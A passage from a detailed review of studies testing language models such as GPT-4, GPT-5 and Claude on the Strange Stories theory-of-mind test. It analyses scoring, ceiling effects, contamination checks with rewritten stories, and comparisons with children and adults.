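|---|---|---|
| People without autism (average) | 11.5 | 40.2 |
| Autistic people (average) | 9.5 | 35.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 13 | 38 |

The second column of scores comes from a different test, in which people read short descriptions of situations and name the emotion the main character feels. A separate group of 54 people without autism took that test.

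GPT-4's perfect score on the Strange Stories was significantly higher than the autistic average (p = 0.02) but not the non-autistic average (p = 0.39). No score on a test this short could have been significantly higher than the non-autistic average. People without autism got about 89% of the stories right, and someone with that chance on each story would get all 13 right about one time in five (0.886¹³ ≈ 0.21). The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 performed at their level.

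GPT-3.5's two errors are more instructive than the totals. One was in the persuasion story, where a woman tells a boy that she will have to drown her kittens if nobody takes them. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she was trying to persuade him, but it also said that nobody could tell whether her statement was true without more details, and it recommended animal shelters and neutering. It lost the point on the truth question, which counts towards the score in the Italian version but not in the 2009 revision. Under Strachan and colleagues' marking scheme, the same answer might well have earned some credit.

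The other error was on the Italian version of the story about the brothers and the paddle. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that Simon's statement was false, but then suggested that the brother might still look under the bed because Simon had named that place. This is a real failure to follow the character's reasoning. Among the autistic participants, 39% also failed this story, and 47% failed the one about the kittens.

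Attanasio and colleagues also compare ChatGPT's long, repetitive and sometimes ambiguous answers to some autistic people's explanations of the stories. People without autism usually answered in one short sentence. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure style systematically. The resemblance is weak evidence of similar reasoning, since ChatGPT tends to write at length on almost any subject.

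GPT-4 had a perfect score on the Strange Stories, but on the emotion test, taken in the same week, it scored slightly below the average for people without autism. This was after the researchers had prompted it a second time to be as precise as possible. Both models often listed several emotions where the test required one.

### "Above human level"

Later authors have generalized from these results about GPT-4. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 performs "above human level" on tests of non-literal communication. A table in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) lists GPT-4's performance on the Strange Stories as equal to or above adults'.

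The reviews of the 2024 study, published by Nature Human Behaviour, were divided. One reviewer wrote that GPT-4 was "absolutely at human level" and wanted the abstract to be less lukewarm. Another saw little use in showing that it could pass tests that had been in the literature for decades. Strachan and colleagues answered that GPT-4 did not pass every test. It scored well below people on a faux pas test, which asks whether someone who made a tactless remark knew the relevant facts.

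"Human level" is hard to define even on the Strange Stories alone, because the average score for adults without autism has varied widely between studies.

| Study | Adults | What counted as correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happé's 1994 study | 10, mostly students, who took the stories home | A correct explanation | 99% |
| Attanasio and colleagues | 54 young Italians, tested individually on paper | Both answers correct | 89% |
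| Jones and colleagues | 28 undergraduates, after exclusions | A correct explanation | 86% |
| Strachan and colleagues | 50 people on Prolific | An answer worth 2 points | 74% |

Part of the spread comes from the marking, since an answer worth 1 point in the last study might have counted as correct in the others. The stories also differed, and the conditions probably matter too, since a student with a free evening and a paid online participant with a page of other tasks have different reasons to write a complete explanation. GPT-4's near-perfect score is well above the lowest of these averages and about level with the highest.

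#### Sessions and people

Strachan and colleagues counted each of the 15 sessions as an independent observation. This is a sensible way to measure how much GPT-4's answers vary, but all 15 sessions come from one system. Running 1,500 sessions would have made the p-value far smaller without adding information about other models or about people in general.

The comparison makes more sense if we ask where one system falls within a range of people. Jones and colleagues did this when they reported the share of students whom GPT-3 outscored. The effect size gives a rough estimate of a similar figure for GPT-4. An r of 0.60 with 15 sessions and 50 people means that a random GPT-4 session beat a random adult about nine times in ten, counting a tie as half a win. Since GPT-4 lost almost no points, nearly all of the remaining tenth must come from ties. That would mean about ten of the 50 adults also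 had full marks.

GPT-4 therefore did better than most of these participants, but probably no better than the best fifth. It is fair to describe this result as "above the average online participant", but not as "above human level", because some participants evidently did as well.

#### Short answers and wandering attention

A model can also score above the human average because the test rewards a bias in its answers. LLaMA2-70B beat the human participants on the faux pas test, apparently because it was biased towards answering that the speaker didn't know, which is always the right answer to the test's key question. When Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions of such stories, LLaMA2-70B answered no differently when the speaker probably did know than when the story gave no indication either way.

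Each of the Strange Stories needs its own explanation, so no single stock answer could earn full marks. But the marking favours answers that spell out the reasoning, as chatbots do by default. Someone who types "because Simon lied" about the missing paddle may understand that Jim will believe the opposite of what Simon says, but can lose a point for not writing it down. The survey accepted answers as short as two characters, and nobody asked participants to say more.

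Answer length is a partial check on this. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4's full-credit answers were longer than people's, but GPT-5's were not. GPT-5 still earned full credit every time, so length is a poor explanation for its perfect score. The comparison left out every human answer that scored 0 or 1, so people may still have lost some points by answering too briefly. The simplest way to find out would be to ask people who give a partial answer whether they can add anything, and then mark the answer again.

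Some online participants may also answer wrongly because they skimmed the story. In the false-belief data that Jones and colleagues used, 513 of 1,156 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk failed at least one simple check that they had read the story. Prolific, a different service, may attract more careful participants. Strachan and colleagues removed 13 people across their whole study because their answers looked machine-written or did not address the question. But they gave only the mental-state stories and not the control stories, which would have helped to distinguish adults who misjudged a character from adults who were skimming.

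The two-point difference between GPT-4 and the adults therefore reflects willingness to explain as well as ability, in unknown proportions. The adults might still have scored lower than GPT-4 if they had tried harder, since GPT-4's lead was large and the GPT-5 study found a gap again with new participants.

#### The ceiling

GPT-4 gave 119 full-credit answers out of 120 and GPT-5 gave 120. Both are at the top of the scale, so the stories can't show whether GPT-5 is better than GPT-4, or whether either is better than an adult with full marks. GPT-4's scores varied so little that Strachan and colleagues could not run one of their planned analyses on them. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) also reports nearly perfect scores for GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and other recent models.

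The 120 answers are 15 answers to each of eight stories, so the evidence is narrower than it looks. It establishes quite firmly that GPT-5 can explain those eight. How well GPT-5 would explain a new story depends on how similar that story is to these, and more answers to the same eight wouldn't show how well it would do. Happé designed the test to detect difficulties in people who had passed simpler ones, so it has little room to measure how far a person or model exceeds the ordinary adult. Separating GPT-4 from GPT-5, or either of them from an attentive adult, would take harder stories.

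## Results for each type of story, from early models to reasoning models

A total score doesn't show which stories a model lost points on. Three studies, from 2023, 2024 and January 2026, include findings about the separate types. All three use stories that researchers at Leiden University put together for the first study, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated tests would be.

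### Eleven models and 37 children

Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on seven types of story, arranged from easiest to hardest: a lie, pretence, a practical joke, a white lie, a misunderstanding, sarcasm and a double bluff. The white lie is Helen's Christmas story, with a pile of books instead of the encyclopedias. Models earned 1 point for correctly saying whether the character's remark was true and up to 2 points for explaining why the character made it. Two expert raters agreed on a mark for each explanation, and the researchers converted the total to a score between 0 and 1.

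Each model received every question in a fresh prompt, so it could not learn from earlier stories. The prompt asked for an accurate answer "without using many words", and the children received similar instructions. This removes some of the advantage that long, explicit answers may have given GPT-4 over online adults.

The 37 children were aged seven and eight and came from a Dutch school and an international school in the Netherlands. They read the stories on a screen, with drawings, and typed their answers. Another 36 children, aged nine and ten, took a different test. In Van Duijn and colleagues' chart, the children's average scores fall as the stories get harder.

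Typing was probably a serious obstacle for the children. They averaged 0.45 on the Sally and Anne task, which most children can answer aloud at four. A child who named the right place but explained nothing would have scored 0.33, so most of them may well have known where Sally would look. A model that outscored these children gave better answers than they managed to type, but their typed answers understate what they understood.

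GPT-4 came close to full marks on all seven types of story. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 scored at or near the children's level on the lie story. On later stories, their scores fell slightly while the children's fell much more, so both models scored well above the children. Google's PaLM2, its chat version and Flan-T5 scored higher than the children only on later stories. Flan-T5 also scored higher than both versions of PaLM2 on the harder stories, although it has only 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and outside estimates put PaLM2 at 175 billion or more.

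### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Four of the 11 models were base models, trained only to predict text. The other seven were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow requests, often by rewarding answers that people preferred. The base models scored below the children on most of the stories. On the hardest stories, all but the smallest base model, Falcon-7B, scored above the children, but mainly because the children did so badly on them.

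Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning resembles part of growing up. Adults reward children for cooperating in conversation, which involves taking the other person's perspective, and tuning rewards a model for something similar. The study can't distinguish this explanation from a simpler one. Base models may be capable of answering correctly but fail to because they continue a text instead of responding to a question. The researchers rewrote the questions as sentences to complete but gave no worked examples for these stories. They acknowledge that the format may still have hidden some of the base models' ability.

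The results of Jones and colleagues favour the simpler explanation, that much of the gain from tuning came from teaching models to answer the question. With examples in the prompt, their largest basic GPT-3 explained 75% of Happé's stories correctly. The 2023 study tested a basic GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, probably the same model, and it scored below seven-year-olds on most types of story. Although the two studies scored answers differently, the gap is large enough to support this explanation.

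The question about truth also makes low scores hard to interpret. The right answer is "no" for the lie, the white lie and the sarcastic remark, so a program that always wrote "no" would get a third of the points on these stories without understanding them. It would get no points for a double bluff like the captured soldier's, because what he says is true.

### Published, altered and new versions

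Each story came in three versions. The first was the published story, which the models had probably seen in training. In the second, the researchers changed little more than the names and objects. The third was a new story of the same type, such as sarcasm or a double bluff.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, GPT-3 and both PaLM2 models scored almost the same on every version of the stories. The scores of Flan-T5 and the small instruction-tuned Falcon dropped sharply as the stories moved away from the published text. Most base models' scores changed little, but they were already lower and had less room to fall. This is good evidence that the larger tuned models were not just reciting answers to familiar stories, and that the smaller ones depended more on familiar wording. The evidence is weaker for any single type of story, because the comparison averages all seven types and could hide a drop on the double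 bluff alone.

However, Van Duijn and colleagues found that even GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored well below the children on a new version of the second-order false-belief task. They suggest that books and online forums contain plenty of sarcasm, jokes and misunderstandings for a model to learn from, but fewer examples of keeping track of who saw what in a physical scene.

### One double bluff in 2024

In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) took their stories from the Leiden set and asked nine models only the open question. GPT-4 and Llama3-70b each graded every answer against a reference answer, giving it 0, 1 or 2 points. An overview in the paper lists 11 stories, but the scores and the graders' agreement figures fit only seven, one of each type. A model could therefore score at most 14 points from each grader, or 28 in total, and its losses are counted from that maximum.

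| Model | Reported score | Points lost out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Llama3-70b, Mixtral-8x22b | 100% | 0 |
| GLM4, Qwen-Turbo | 96.5% | 1 |
| ChatGPT, Mistral-7b | 89.5% | 3 |
| Llama3-8b, Mixtral-8x7b | 85.5% | 4 |

Li and colleagues report that the double bluff caused trouble for the four models in the bottom two rows. ChatGPT and Mistral-7b may have lost points only on that story, if one grader gave 0 and the other gave 1. Llama3-8b and Mixtral-8x7b each lost four points and must have lost some of them on other stories. A model can lose four points on one story only if both graders give it 0, and the graders did not fully agree on these two models.

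The researchers conclude that these models have a general limitation with complex second-order reasoning. A single story is weak evidence for this, and their other results suggest a broader problem. ChatGPT got only 17.5% of the false-belief items right, and Mistral-7b got 5% of those in which someone moves an object while the main character is away. These items need only a first-order belief, so nested beliefs can't be the only difficulty. The marking was strict, since each item required two correct answers. Still, people usually master such tasks years before they can explain a double bluff, and the order was reversed for these models.

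### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. For a 2025 bachelor's thesis at Leiden, *The Impact of Reasoning on LLM performance in ToM tasks*, de Haan gave the 2023 tests to several reasoning models. De Haan and two supervisors, Peter van der Putten and Max van Duijn, published a later version in January 2026 as *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*.

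The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. They also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off, which made five sets of results. Each answer earned up to 2 points, and any reasoning a model displayed counted as its explanation. GPT-5 showed little of its reasoning, so the researchers asked it separately to explain its answers.

All five models scored 1.00 on lies, pretence, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings. The only lost points were on sarcasm and the double bluff. The scores are consistent with three stories of each type, presumably the published, lightly altered and new versions from 2023. With 6 points available per type, a score of 0.83 means one lost point and 0.67 means two.

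| Model | Sarcasm | Double bluff | Points lost out of 42 on all seven types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Claude with reasoning | 0.83 | 0.83 | 2 |
| Claude without reasoning | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2 |

The five together lost 6 of 210 points, 4 on double bluffs and 2 on sarcasm. Claude scored 40 out of 42 both with and without reasoning. With reasoning it gained one point on double bluffs and lost one on sarcasm, so its lower score of 0.67 on double bluffs without reasoning is only weak evidence that reasoning helps with them.

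The results on the stories therefore don't support the paper's main argument, that training in reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach. The evidence for that argument comes from altered false-belief tasks that the researchers wrote, on which Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning and 7 without it.

Those tasks also produced much worse failures than the stories did. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. The flower is in plain view, so Adu will see it as soon as he comes back. All five models got this wrong. Claude called it a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. It evidently recognised a familiar kind of puzzle but missed the detail that changed the answer.

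The researchers wrote new false-belief tasks because the earlier ones were public and might have been in the training data. But the 2026 study reused the Strange Stories from 2023, which were also public, including the versions that were new in 2023. Some of its perfect scores may be partly due to the models having seen the stories in training.

### The hiding place and the flour

The points lost on double bluffs seem to come from one story about hide-and-seek. The hider is very smart and doesn't want the seeker to find them immediately. They can hide behind a tree or in a shed, and the shed would conceal them better. They realise the shed is the obvious choice but hide there anyway. The intended explanation is that the hider is double bluffing, because they think the seeker will expect a smart player to avoid the obvious place.

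Claude, with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 considered and rejected this explanation. Their answer was that the player chose the shed because it was the better hiding place, which was enough to avoid being found at once. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* mentions errors on only two of the Strange Stories, so Claude without reasoning probably lost both its points here.

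A small extension of the captured soldier calculation shows that the rejected and chosen explanations are both coherent. Suppose that the seeker checks the tree first with probability q and the shed first otherwise, and that a search finds a player hiding there with probability t behind the tree and s in the shed. The probability of being found immediately is then qt behind the tree and (1 − q)s in the shed, so the shed is safer when q is greater than s/(s + t).

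If the two places hide a player equally well, q has to be above one half, as in the soldier's story, so the player needs a reason to think that the seeker will avoid the obvious place. But if a seeker always spots someone behind the tree and spots someone in the shed only half the time, q only has to be above one third. The shed can then be the better choice even when the seeker is more likely to start there, and the player doesn't have to outwit anyone. Better concealment is therefore a second possible motive for hiding in the shed. The soldier's story has no such motive, because neither location hides tanks better than the other. Whether the models' answer deserves full credit depends on how the test is scored.

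The sarcasm story has a similar problem. A father asks his son to clean the kitchen. The boy starts on the insides of the cupboards too, and a pack of flour falls out and bursts everywhere. The father walks in and remarks on how clean everything is. Claude with reasoning and Grok-3-mini both considered sarcasm, then decided that the father had seen only the clean part of the room. Grok-3-mini had also considered that he might be encouraging the boy after the accident.

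The researchers suggest that a model can't picture the kitchen and so doesn't infer how obvious the mess would be. This may be part of the reason, but the other three models couldn't picture it either and still answered correctly, and the word "everywhere" is a decent clue by itself. On both stories, the models that lost points had considered the intended motive but chose another. The nine-year-old's answer about the soldier failed differently, because it didn't include the idea that the captors would disbelieve him.

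### The same order as in children?

The models' few errors were on the two story types that came last in the 2023 study. O'Hare and colleagues collected figures from children that allow a comparison of all seven types, with one story for each.

| Type | Children's story | Average at 7 (of 2) | Average at 12 (of 2) | Points earned by the five model set-ups in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Dentist | 1.44 | 1.29 | 100% |
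| Pretence | Bananas | 1.50 | 1.86 | 100% |
| Joke | Haircut | 0.69 | 1.71 | 100% |
| White lie | Hat | 1.31 | 1.86 | 100% |
| Misunderstanding | Glove | 0.69 | 1.43 | 100% |
| Sarcasm | Picnic | 0.62 | 1.71 | 93% |
| Double bluff | Ping-pong | 0.56 | 0.86 | 87% |

The seven-year-olds' scores rank the story types in nearly the same order as the models' scores. The children scored lowest on sarcasm and the double bluff, and only slightly higher on the joke and the misunderstanding. In an earlier study, *Theory of Mind*, Van Duijn, de Valk and colleagues tested GPT-3 and 44 children aged five to seven, and both also made more errors on questions about irony and sarcasm.

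The order has changed by the age of twelve, when the score for sarcasm has risen from 0.62 to 1.71 and overtaken the score for the plain lie, which has hardly moved since the age of seven. Only the double bluff is still at the bottom. There is therefore no single human order to compare the models with, and a model that scored lower on sarcasm than on the plain lie would resemble a seven-year-old more than a twelve-year-old in that respect.

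The agreement on double bluffs is also less impressive than it looks, because the children and the models had trouble with different stories. The children's story was the one about the brothers and the paddle, which is called a double bluff but isn't really one, and they had trouble taking a liar's statement to mean its opposite. The models lost their points on the hide-and-seek story, where the player may really be exploiting what the seeker expects, because they had trouble choosing between two sensible motives.

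Two stories that the published test labels "double bluff" may not measure the same thing. Nawaz and colleagues grouped stories on which children's scores rose and fell together, and the two double bluffs were in different groups, as were the two misunderstandings. White lies were easier overall than double bluffs, which fits the other results with children, but a child's score on one double bluff did not reliably predict their score on the other.

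### What three stories per type can support

In the 2026 result, models had trouble with only two of the 21 stories, and both were among the six sarcasm and double-bluff stories. Two stories picked at random would both come from those six about one time in 14 (15 of the 210 possible pairs), so this is mild evidence that these types are harder for models. Three of the five models lost points on the same story, but that adds little evidence because they may all have been reacting to the same ambiguity.

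A perfect score on three stories is also weak evidence of mastery. If the stories were a random sample of possible double bluffs, a model that failed one double bluff in five would still get all three right about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and a model that failed three in five would do so about one time in 16. GPT-5 scored 1.00 and Claude 0.83, but the two could be equally good at double bluffs, or Claude could even be better.

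A model would have to get 29 different double bluffs right in a row before a failure rate of one in ten could be ruled out at the usual 5% level. In each story, as in the soldier's story, the setting would also have to leave only one good reason for what the character does.

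## Rewritten, shortened and newly written stories

A model can also score high by memorizing the answers. White and colleagues printed all eight mental-state stories in 2009, and other researchers have since reproduced several of them alongside the scoring guide. Much of the text used to train language models comes from the internet, so the training data may include many copies of the captured soldier's story, some of them next to the answer that earns 2 points.

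Researchers use the term contamination for test material that appears in training data, and *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* repeats a call for tests that resist it. One of the Nature Human Behaviour reviewers illustrated this with multiplication. A child who correctly multiplies 241 by 3,728 probably knows how to multiply, because the child is unlikely to have seen that problem before. But if a program's training text contains 10,000 copies of the problem with its answer, 898,448, a correct answer is almost no evidence that the program can multiply, and a problem it has never seen would be a better test.

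Researchers can ask people whether they have taken the test before and exclude those who have, as Zhao and colleagues did with nine participants. They usually can't check whether a model has seen the test, because developers rarely publish their training text. Instead, they change the stories, using different changes to rule out different shortcuts.

| Change to the story | What a high score then rules out | What it leaves open |
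|---|---|---|
| New names and objects | Recall that depends on the exact wording | Recall of the plot |
| New story with the same logic | Recall of a particular plot and its answer | Recognising a familiar type, such as a double bluff |
| Fewer cues | Dependence on repeated or explicit hints | Recall of the published story, which is still recognisable |
| Added irrelevant details | A tendency to seize on any striking detail | Recall of the published story |
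| Same remark from an honest speaker | A habit of finding a hidden motive in every remark | Whether the model can explain harder deceptions |

In 2023, Van Duijn and colleagues changed names in the published stories and wrote new ones, and the larger instruction-tuned models did about as well on these as on the published versions. But models may not need to attend closely to a new story's details. *TactfulToM* (2025), a test built around white lies, reports that models did much better on lies they could guess from common sense than on lies that depended on the particular situation.

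### Four new stories

For *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues wrote four stories with the same logic as the published ones but different content. They reasoned that if a model did significantly worse on these, its good performance on the published stories was probably due to training on them. They consider this a convincing check for the Strange Stories, where the model has to write its own explanation. They trust it less for false-belief tasks, which are so regular in structure that a model could learn a rule for answering them.

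The 50 human participants also answered the new stories, which helps show whether these were harder or easier. On the study's hinting task, for example, people and LLaMA2-70B both did better on the new items, so those items were probably easier.

Neither the people nor any of the models scored significantly differently on the new Strange Stories than on the published ones (all p > 0.085). This alone does not show that the scores were equal, so Strachan and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor above 1 favours a difference, and a factor below 1 favours no difference. Researchers commonly treat anything between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

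| Who answered | Bayes factor | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.22 | The data are about 4.5 times as likely if there is no difference |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.46 | The data are about 2.2 times as likely if there is no difference |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.46 | The data are about 1.5 times as likely if there is a difference |
| GPT-4 | None | The scores varied too little to calculate one |

Only the result for people is outside the inconclusive range, so the paper's claim of "no differences" for any model is too strong for LLaMA2-70B and GPT-3.5.

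GPT-4's result is more convincing, even without a Bayes factor. GPT-4 earned full credit on 119 of 120 answers to the published stories, and its scores varied so little that it must have earned nearly full marks on the new ones too. It answered the new stories in April 2023, when they can't have been in its training data, so recalling published answers is a poor explanation for its success. But there were only four new stories, and a model with a 20% chance of failing each one would still get all four right about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

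A smaller weakness is that the new stories always came last, after the model had answered the eight published ones in the same chat. This practice could have offset their unfamiliarity. GPT-3.5 did not improve over a session when the stories came in random order, so practice probably didn't help it much. GPT-4 made too few errors for anyone to tell whether practice helped it.

The four stories are also no longer new. Strachan and colleagues posted them online with every answer they collected and its mark. This lets others check the work, but later models may have been trained on the stories and hundreds of marked answers. Testing a 2026 model properly requires new stories that stay private until the test is over. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a further precaution that Michal Kosinski took with false-belief tasks. A research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis wrote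 40 new ones, so the assistant could not have tailored them to the result he expected.

### Fewer cues and more distractions

A new story can contain as many helpful phrases as an old one, so Babarczy and colleagues kept the published stories and changed how much help the wording gave. They used 34 stories in four categories.

| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-state stories | 8 | Why the captured soldier says that the tanks are in the mountains |
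| Physical events | 12 | Why an alarm goes off after a burglar steps on something furry |
| Real animals | 8 | Why a very small chicken has few feathers left |
| Invented animals | 6 | How scavengers that climb badly can feed on mountain animals called floots |

The researchers wrote the invented-animal stories themselves, to limit how much a reader could rely on general knowledge. Someone who has heard of a pecking order can easily explain the chicken's missing feathers, but floots are made up, so the reader has to use the story. In it, floots climb so high that the lack of oxygen makes them drowsy. Presumably they then fall, and the scavengers eat them at the bottom.

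Each story had seven versions: the original, three with fewer and fewer cues, and three with more and more distraction. The paper reports results for the original, the version with the fewest cues and the version with the most distraction. The researchers made the shortened version by cutting repeated clues, explicit mentions of mental states and words that signal cause and effect. They made the distracting version by adding two facts that they considered irrelevant.

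The five models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and three much smaller ones: Google's Gemma 2, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi 3. The smaller models have between 8 and 14 billion parameters, few enough for the researchers to run them on a personal computer. Each model answered every version five times and was prompted to include its reasoning.

The human participants were 30 university students, native speakers of Hungarian with advanced certificates in English. The researchers randomly assigned each student to the original, shortened or distracting stories, which makes about ten students per version if the groups were equal. One person scored each answer from 0 to 2. The models had two small advantages over the students. They had the story in their prompt, whereas the students typed each answer on a separate screen that showed the question but not the story, and the researchers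 asked only the models for their reasoning.

GPT-4o's overall score did not differ significantly from the students' (p = 0.186), while the other four models scored clearly lower. GPT-4o and the students both averaged at least 1.84 out of 2 on the mental-state, physical and real-animal stories. On the invented-animal stories, the students averaged 1.52 and GPT-4o 1.43. The weaker models also found the invented-animal stories hardest, followed by the mental-state stories.

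Babarczy and colleagues report the effects of the changes on a logarithmic scale. The next table converts these effects into odds ratios. A value of 0.50 means that a change halved the odds of reaching any given mark or better. If someone earned full credit 95% of the time, this would reduce the rate to about 90%.

| Who answered | Odds with fewer cues | Odds with distraction | Did losing cues hurt more than it hurt people? |
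|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.78 (not significant) | 0.33 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 (not significant) | 0.66 (not significant) | No significant difference (p = 0.425) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.49 | No significant difference (p = 0.136) |
| Phi 3 | 0.18 | 0.37 | Yes (p = 0.001) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.22 | 0.30 | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.13 | 0.22 | Yes (p < 0.001) |

Losing cues hurt the three small models significantly more than it did people. The students did almost as well on the shortened stories as on the originals, so the shortened set as a whole was still answerable. This is fairly good evidence that the small models depended on cues that people could do without. Babarczy and colleagues also conclude that GPT-3.5 is more vulnerable than people, but their direct comparison doesn't support this.

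Neither change significantly lowered GPT-4o's scores, but the changes may still have had an effect. The 95% interval for the odds ratio with fewer cues runs from about 0.25 to 1.15, which is compatible with anything from a large drop in the odds to a slight rise. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4o coped with the changes about as well as the students did.

Irrelevant facts in a story also lowered the students' scores, and no model differed significantly from them in this respect. Losing points to such facts is therefore not a weakness specific to models.

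Some of these results depend on the statistical method. In an earlier report on the same five models and 30 students, Babarczy and colleagues treated the students as a single model and used a different kind of analysis. Distraction then had no significant effect on the students or any of the models, and Gemma 2 did not differ from the students overall. The study's most dependable finding is that losing cues hurt the three small models but did not significantly hurt GPT-4o or the students, because this result appeared in both analyses.

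The finding's implications for theory of mind are less clear. The analysis of the changes combines all 34 stories, and 26 of them are about animals or physical events, so the small models may have lost most of their points on those. The paper also gives no separate scores for double bluffs, white lies and misunderstandings, which make up only six of the 34 stories, so it doesn't show whether losing cues makes a double bluff harder than a white lie.

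GPT-4o averaged at least 1.84 out of 2 across the original, shortened and distracting versions of the mental-state stories. Even if it got full marks on the other two versions, it must have averaged at least 1.52 on the shortened stories (3 × 1.84 − 4 = 1.52), so it can't have failed more than one of those eight stories every time.

### The altered tank stories

The paper prints both altered versions of the captured soldier's story, which show how hard it is to change a story without changing its answer. In the original, the captors "know that" the prisoner will not want to reveal where the tanks are and will therefore lie. Babarczy and colleagues crossed out "They know that" in the shortened version, so the sentence no longer describes what the captors think.

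Without the captors' thoughts, the reader has to supply four of the five steps in a full explanation instead of two. Most adults can probably do this, because they know that soldiers distrust what an enemy prisoner says. But the story now also tests that background knowledge.

Shortening the story also makes other answers more reasonable. The double bluff makes sense only if the captors will probably disbelieve the prisoner, and the shortened version no longer includes their view. A reader who thinks they might well believe him has to find another motive. The prisoner may hope they will walk into an ambush, or he may have given up. The scoring guide still gives 2 points only for the double bluff, so a sensible reader could lose points.

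For the distracting version, the researchers added that the prisoner "suffered a serious concussion" in the fighting and that the Blue army's tanks can relocate very quickly. Both details have some relevance. A man with a concussion might be confused and blurt out the truth, although the story still describes him as very clever. Under the scoring guide, this explanation would probably earn no points because it misses the double bluff.

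The fast tanks are a bigger problem. The nine-year-old who thought the captors would believe the prisoner had to invent someone to move the tanks before the captors arrived. In the distracting version, the story already suggests that the tanks might move, so the prisoner could tell the truth because he expects them to be gone by the time anyone reaches the mountains.

This changes the calculation from the original story. Let q again be the probability that the captors disbelieve him, and let m be the probability that the tanks leave the mountains before a search there. Telling the truth saves the tanks with probability q + (1 − q)m, and lying saves them with probability (1 − q) + qm. The difference is (2q − 1)(1 − m), so the truth is still better when q is above one half, but its advantage shrinks as m grows. If the captors are certain to disbelieve him and m is 0.9, the truth saves the tanks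 every time and a lie saves them 90% of the time. His answer then makes little difference, so the reader has less reason to look for a clever plan behind it.

A lower score on either version could therefore mean weaker reasoning or a reasonable answer that the scoring guide doesn't cover. The students' results are reassuring about the shortened stories as a set but not about the distracting ones, on which the students did clearly worse. They may have lost concentration or used the added facts in ways that lowered their scores. Separate scores and sample answers for each story would help distinguish these explanations.

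Cleaner changes are possible. The mildest shortened version removed only repetitions, so it should have left the captors' expectation in place, but the paper doesn't report its results. A distracting version could mention the colour of the prisoner's uniform instead of a head injury. Researchers could also ask people to explain each altered story before giving it to a model, and drop any story for which people suggest several good motives.

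### Stories with an honest speaker

In the published double-bluff, white-lie and persuasion stories, someone has a motive that their words don't reveal. The question "Why does he say that?" also suggests there is something to find. A model that suspected a hidden motive behind every remark would therefore have an advantage. It would still have to identify the right motive, and it would go wrong if it suspected Mrs Peabody, who means exactly what she says. But the test can't show whether such a model would recognise an ordinary honest remark.

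None of the studies described so far tests models on matched Strange Stories in which the speaker is plainly sincere. Strachan and colleagues included matched controls in their other tests, such as sincere remarks in the irony test, but describe none for the Strange Stories. Babarczy and colleagues' control stories are about animals and physical events. The seven story types in the Leiden set all involve deception, play, sarcasm or a misunderstanding.

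Stories about forgetting come closest to testing whether a model accepts an ordinary remark. They appear in both Happé's original test and *CogToM* (2026), a recent collection of theory-of-mind tasks for models. Someone who has forgotten a fact can say something false without meaning to mislead anyone, but the remark is still odd enough to need an explanation, so it doesn't count as ordinary.

A matched story would need only a small change, with the character's words left as they are.

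| Story | Possible change | Right explanation | Answer from a model that suspects everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured soldier | The prisoner secretly wants the Red army to win, and his captors know it | He wants them to find the tanks | He is double bluffing |
| Ugly hat | Peter thinks the hat is beautiful | He likes it | He wants to spare his aunt's feelings |
| Encyclopedias | Helen has waited all year for a set of encyclopedias | She is pleased | She wants to spare her parents' feelings |

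Suppose two models explain every real double bluff correctly, but the first also reports a double bluff in 80% of honest stories and the second in only 5%. They get the same score on the published test. If half of all stories were double bluffs, the first model's reports of a double bluff would be right about 56% of the time (1/1.8), and the second's about 95% of the time (1/1.05). The gap would matter even more in ordinary conversation, where double bluffs are rare.

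This kind of bias is a realistic concern because Strachan and colleagues found a similar one in their faux pas test. They wrote versions in which a harmless remark, such as "Do you know where the bar is?", replaced the tactless one, and asked whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have. LLaMA2-70B answered yes every time, GPT-3.5 71% of the time, GPT-4 15% and people 19%. LLaMA2-70B's scores on the Strange Stories might therefore partly reflect a general tendency to find fault or hidden meaning. This is less likely for GPT-4, which responded to the harmless remarks much as people did.

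Some later models also give a simple motive, as Claude and DeepSeek R1 did for the hide-and-seek story in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They evidently don't infer a bluff wherever one is possible, although this is only one story, and they lost points for their answers.

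## Multiple-choice versions and tests built around white lies

Free-text explanations take a long time to mark, so most tests that use them are small. Since 2024, several research groups have written much larger sets of stories with answer options that a program can mark. One group has also built a large test entirely from white lies. Models do much worse on it than on the stories about the hat and the encyclopedias, although its design and marking account for some of the difference.

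### 201 stories with answer options

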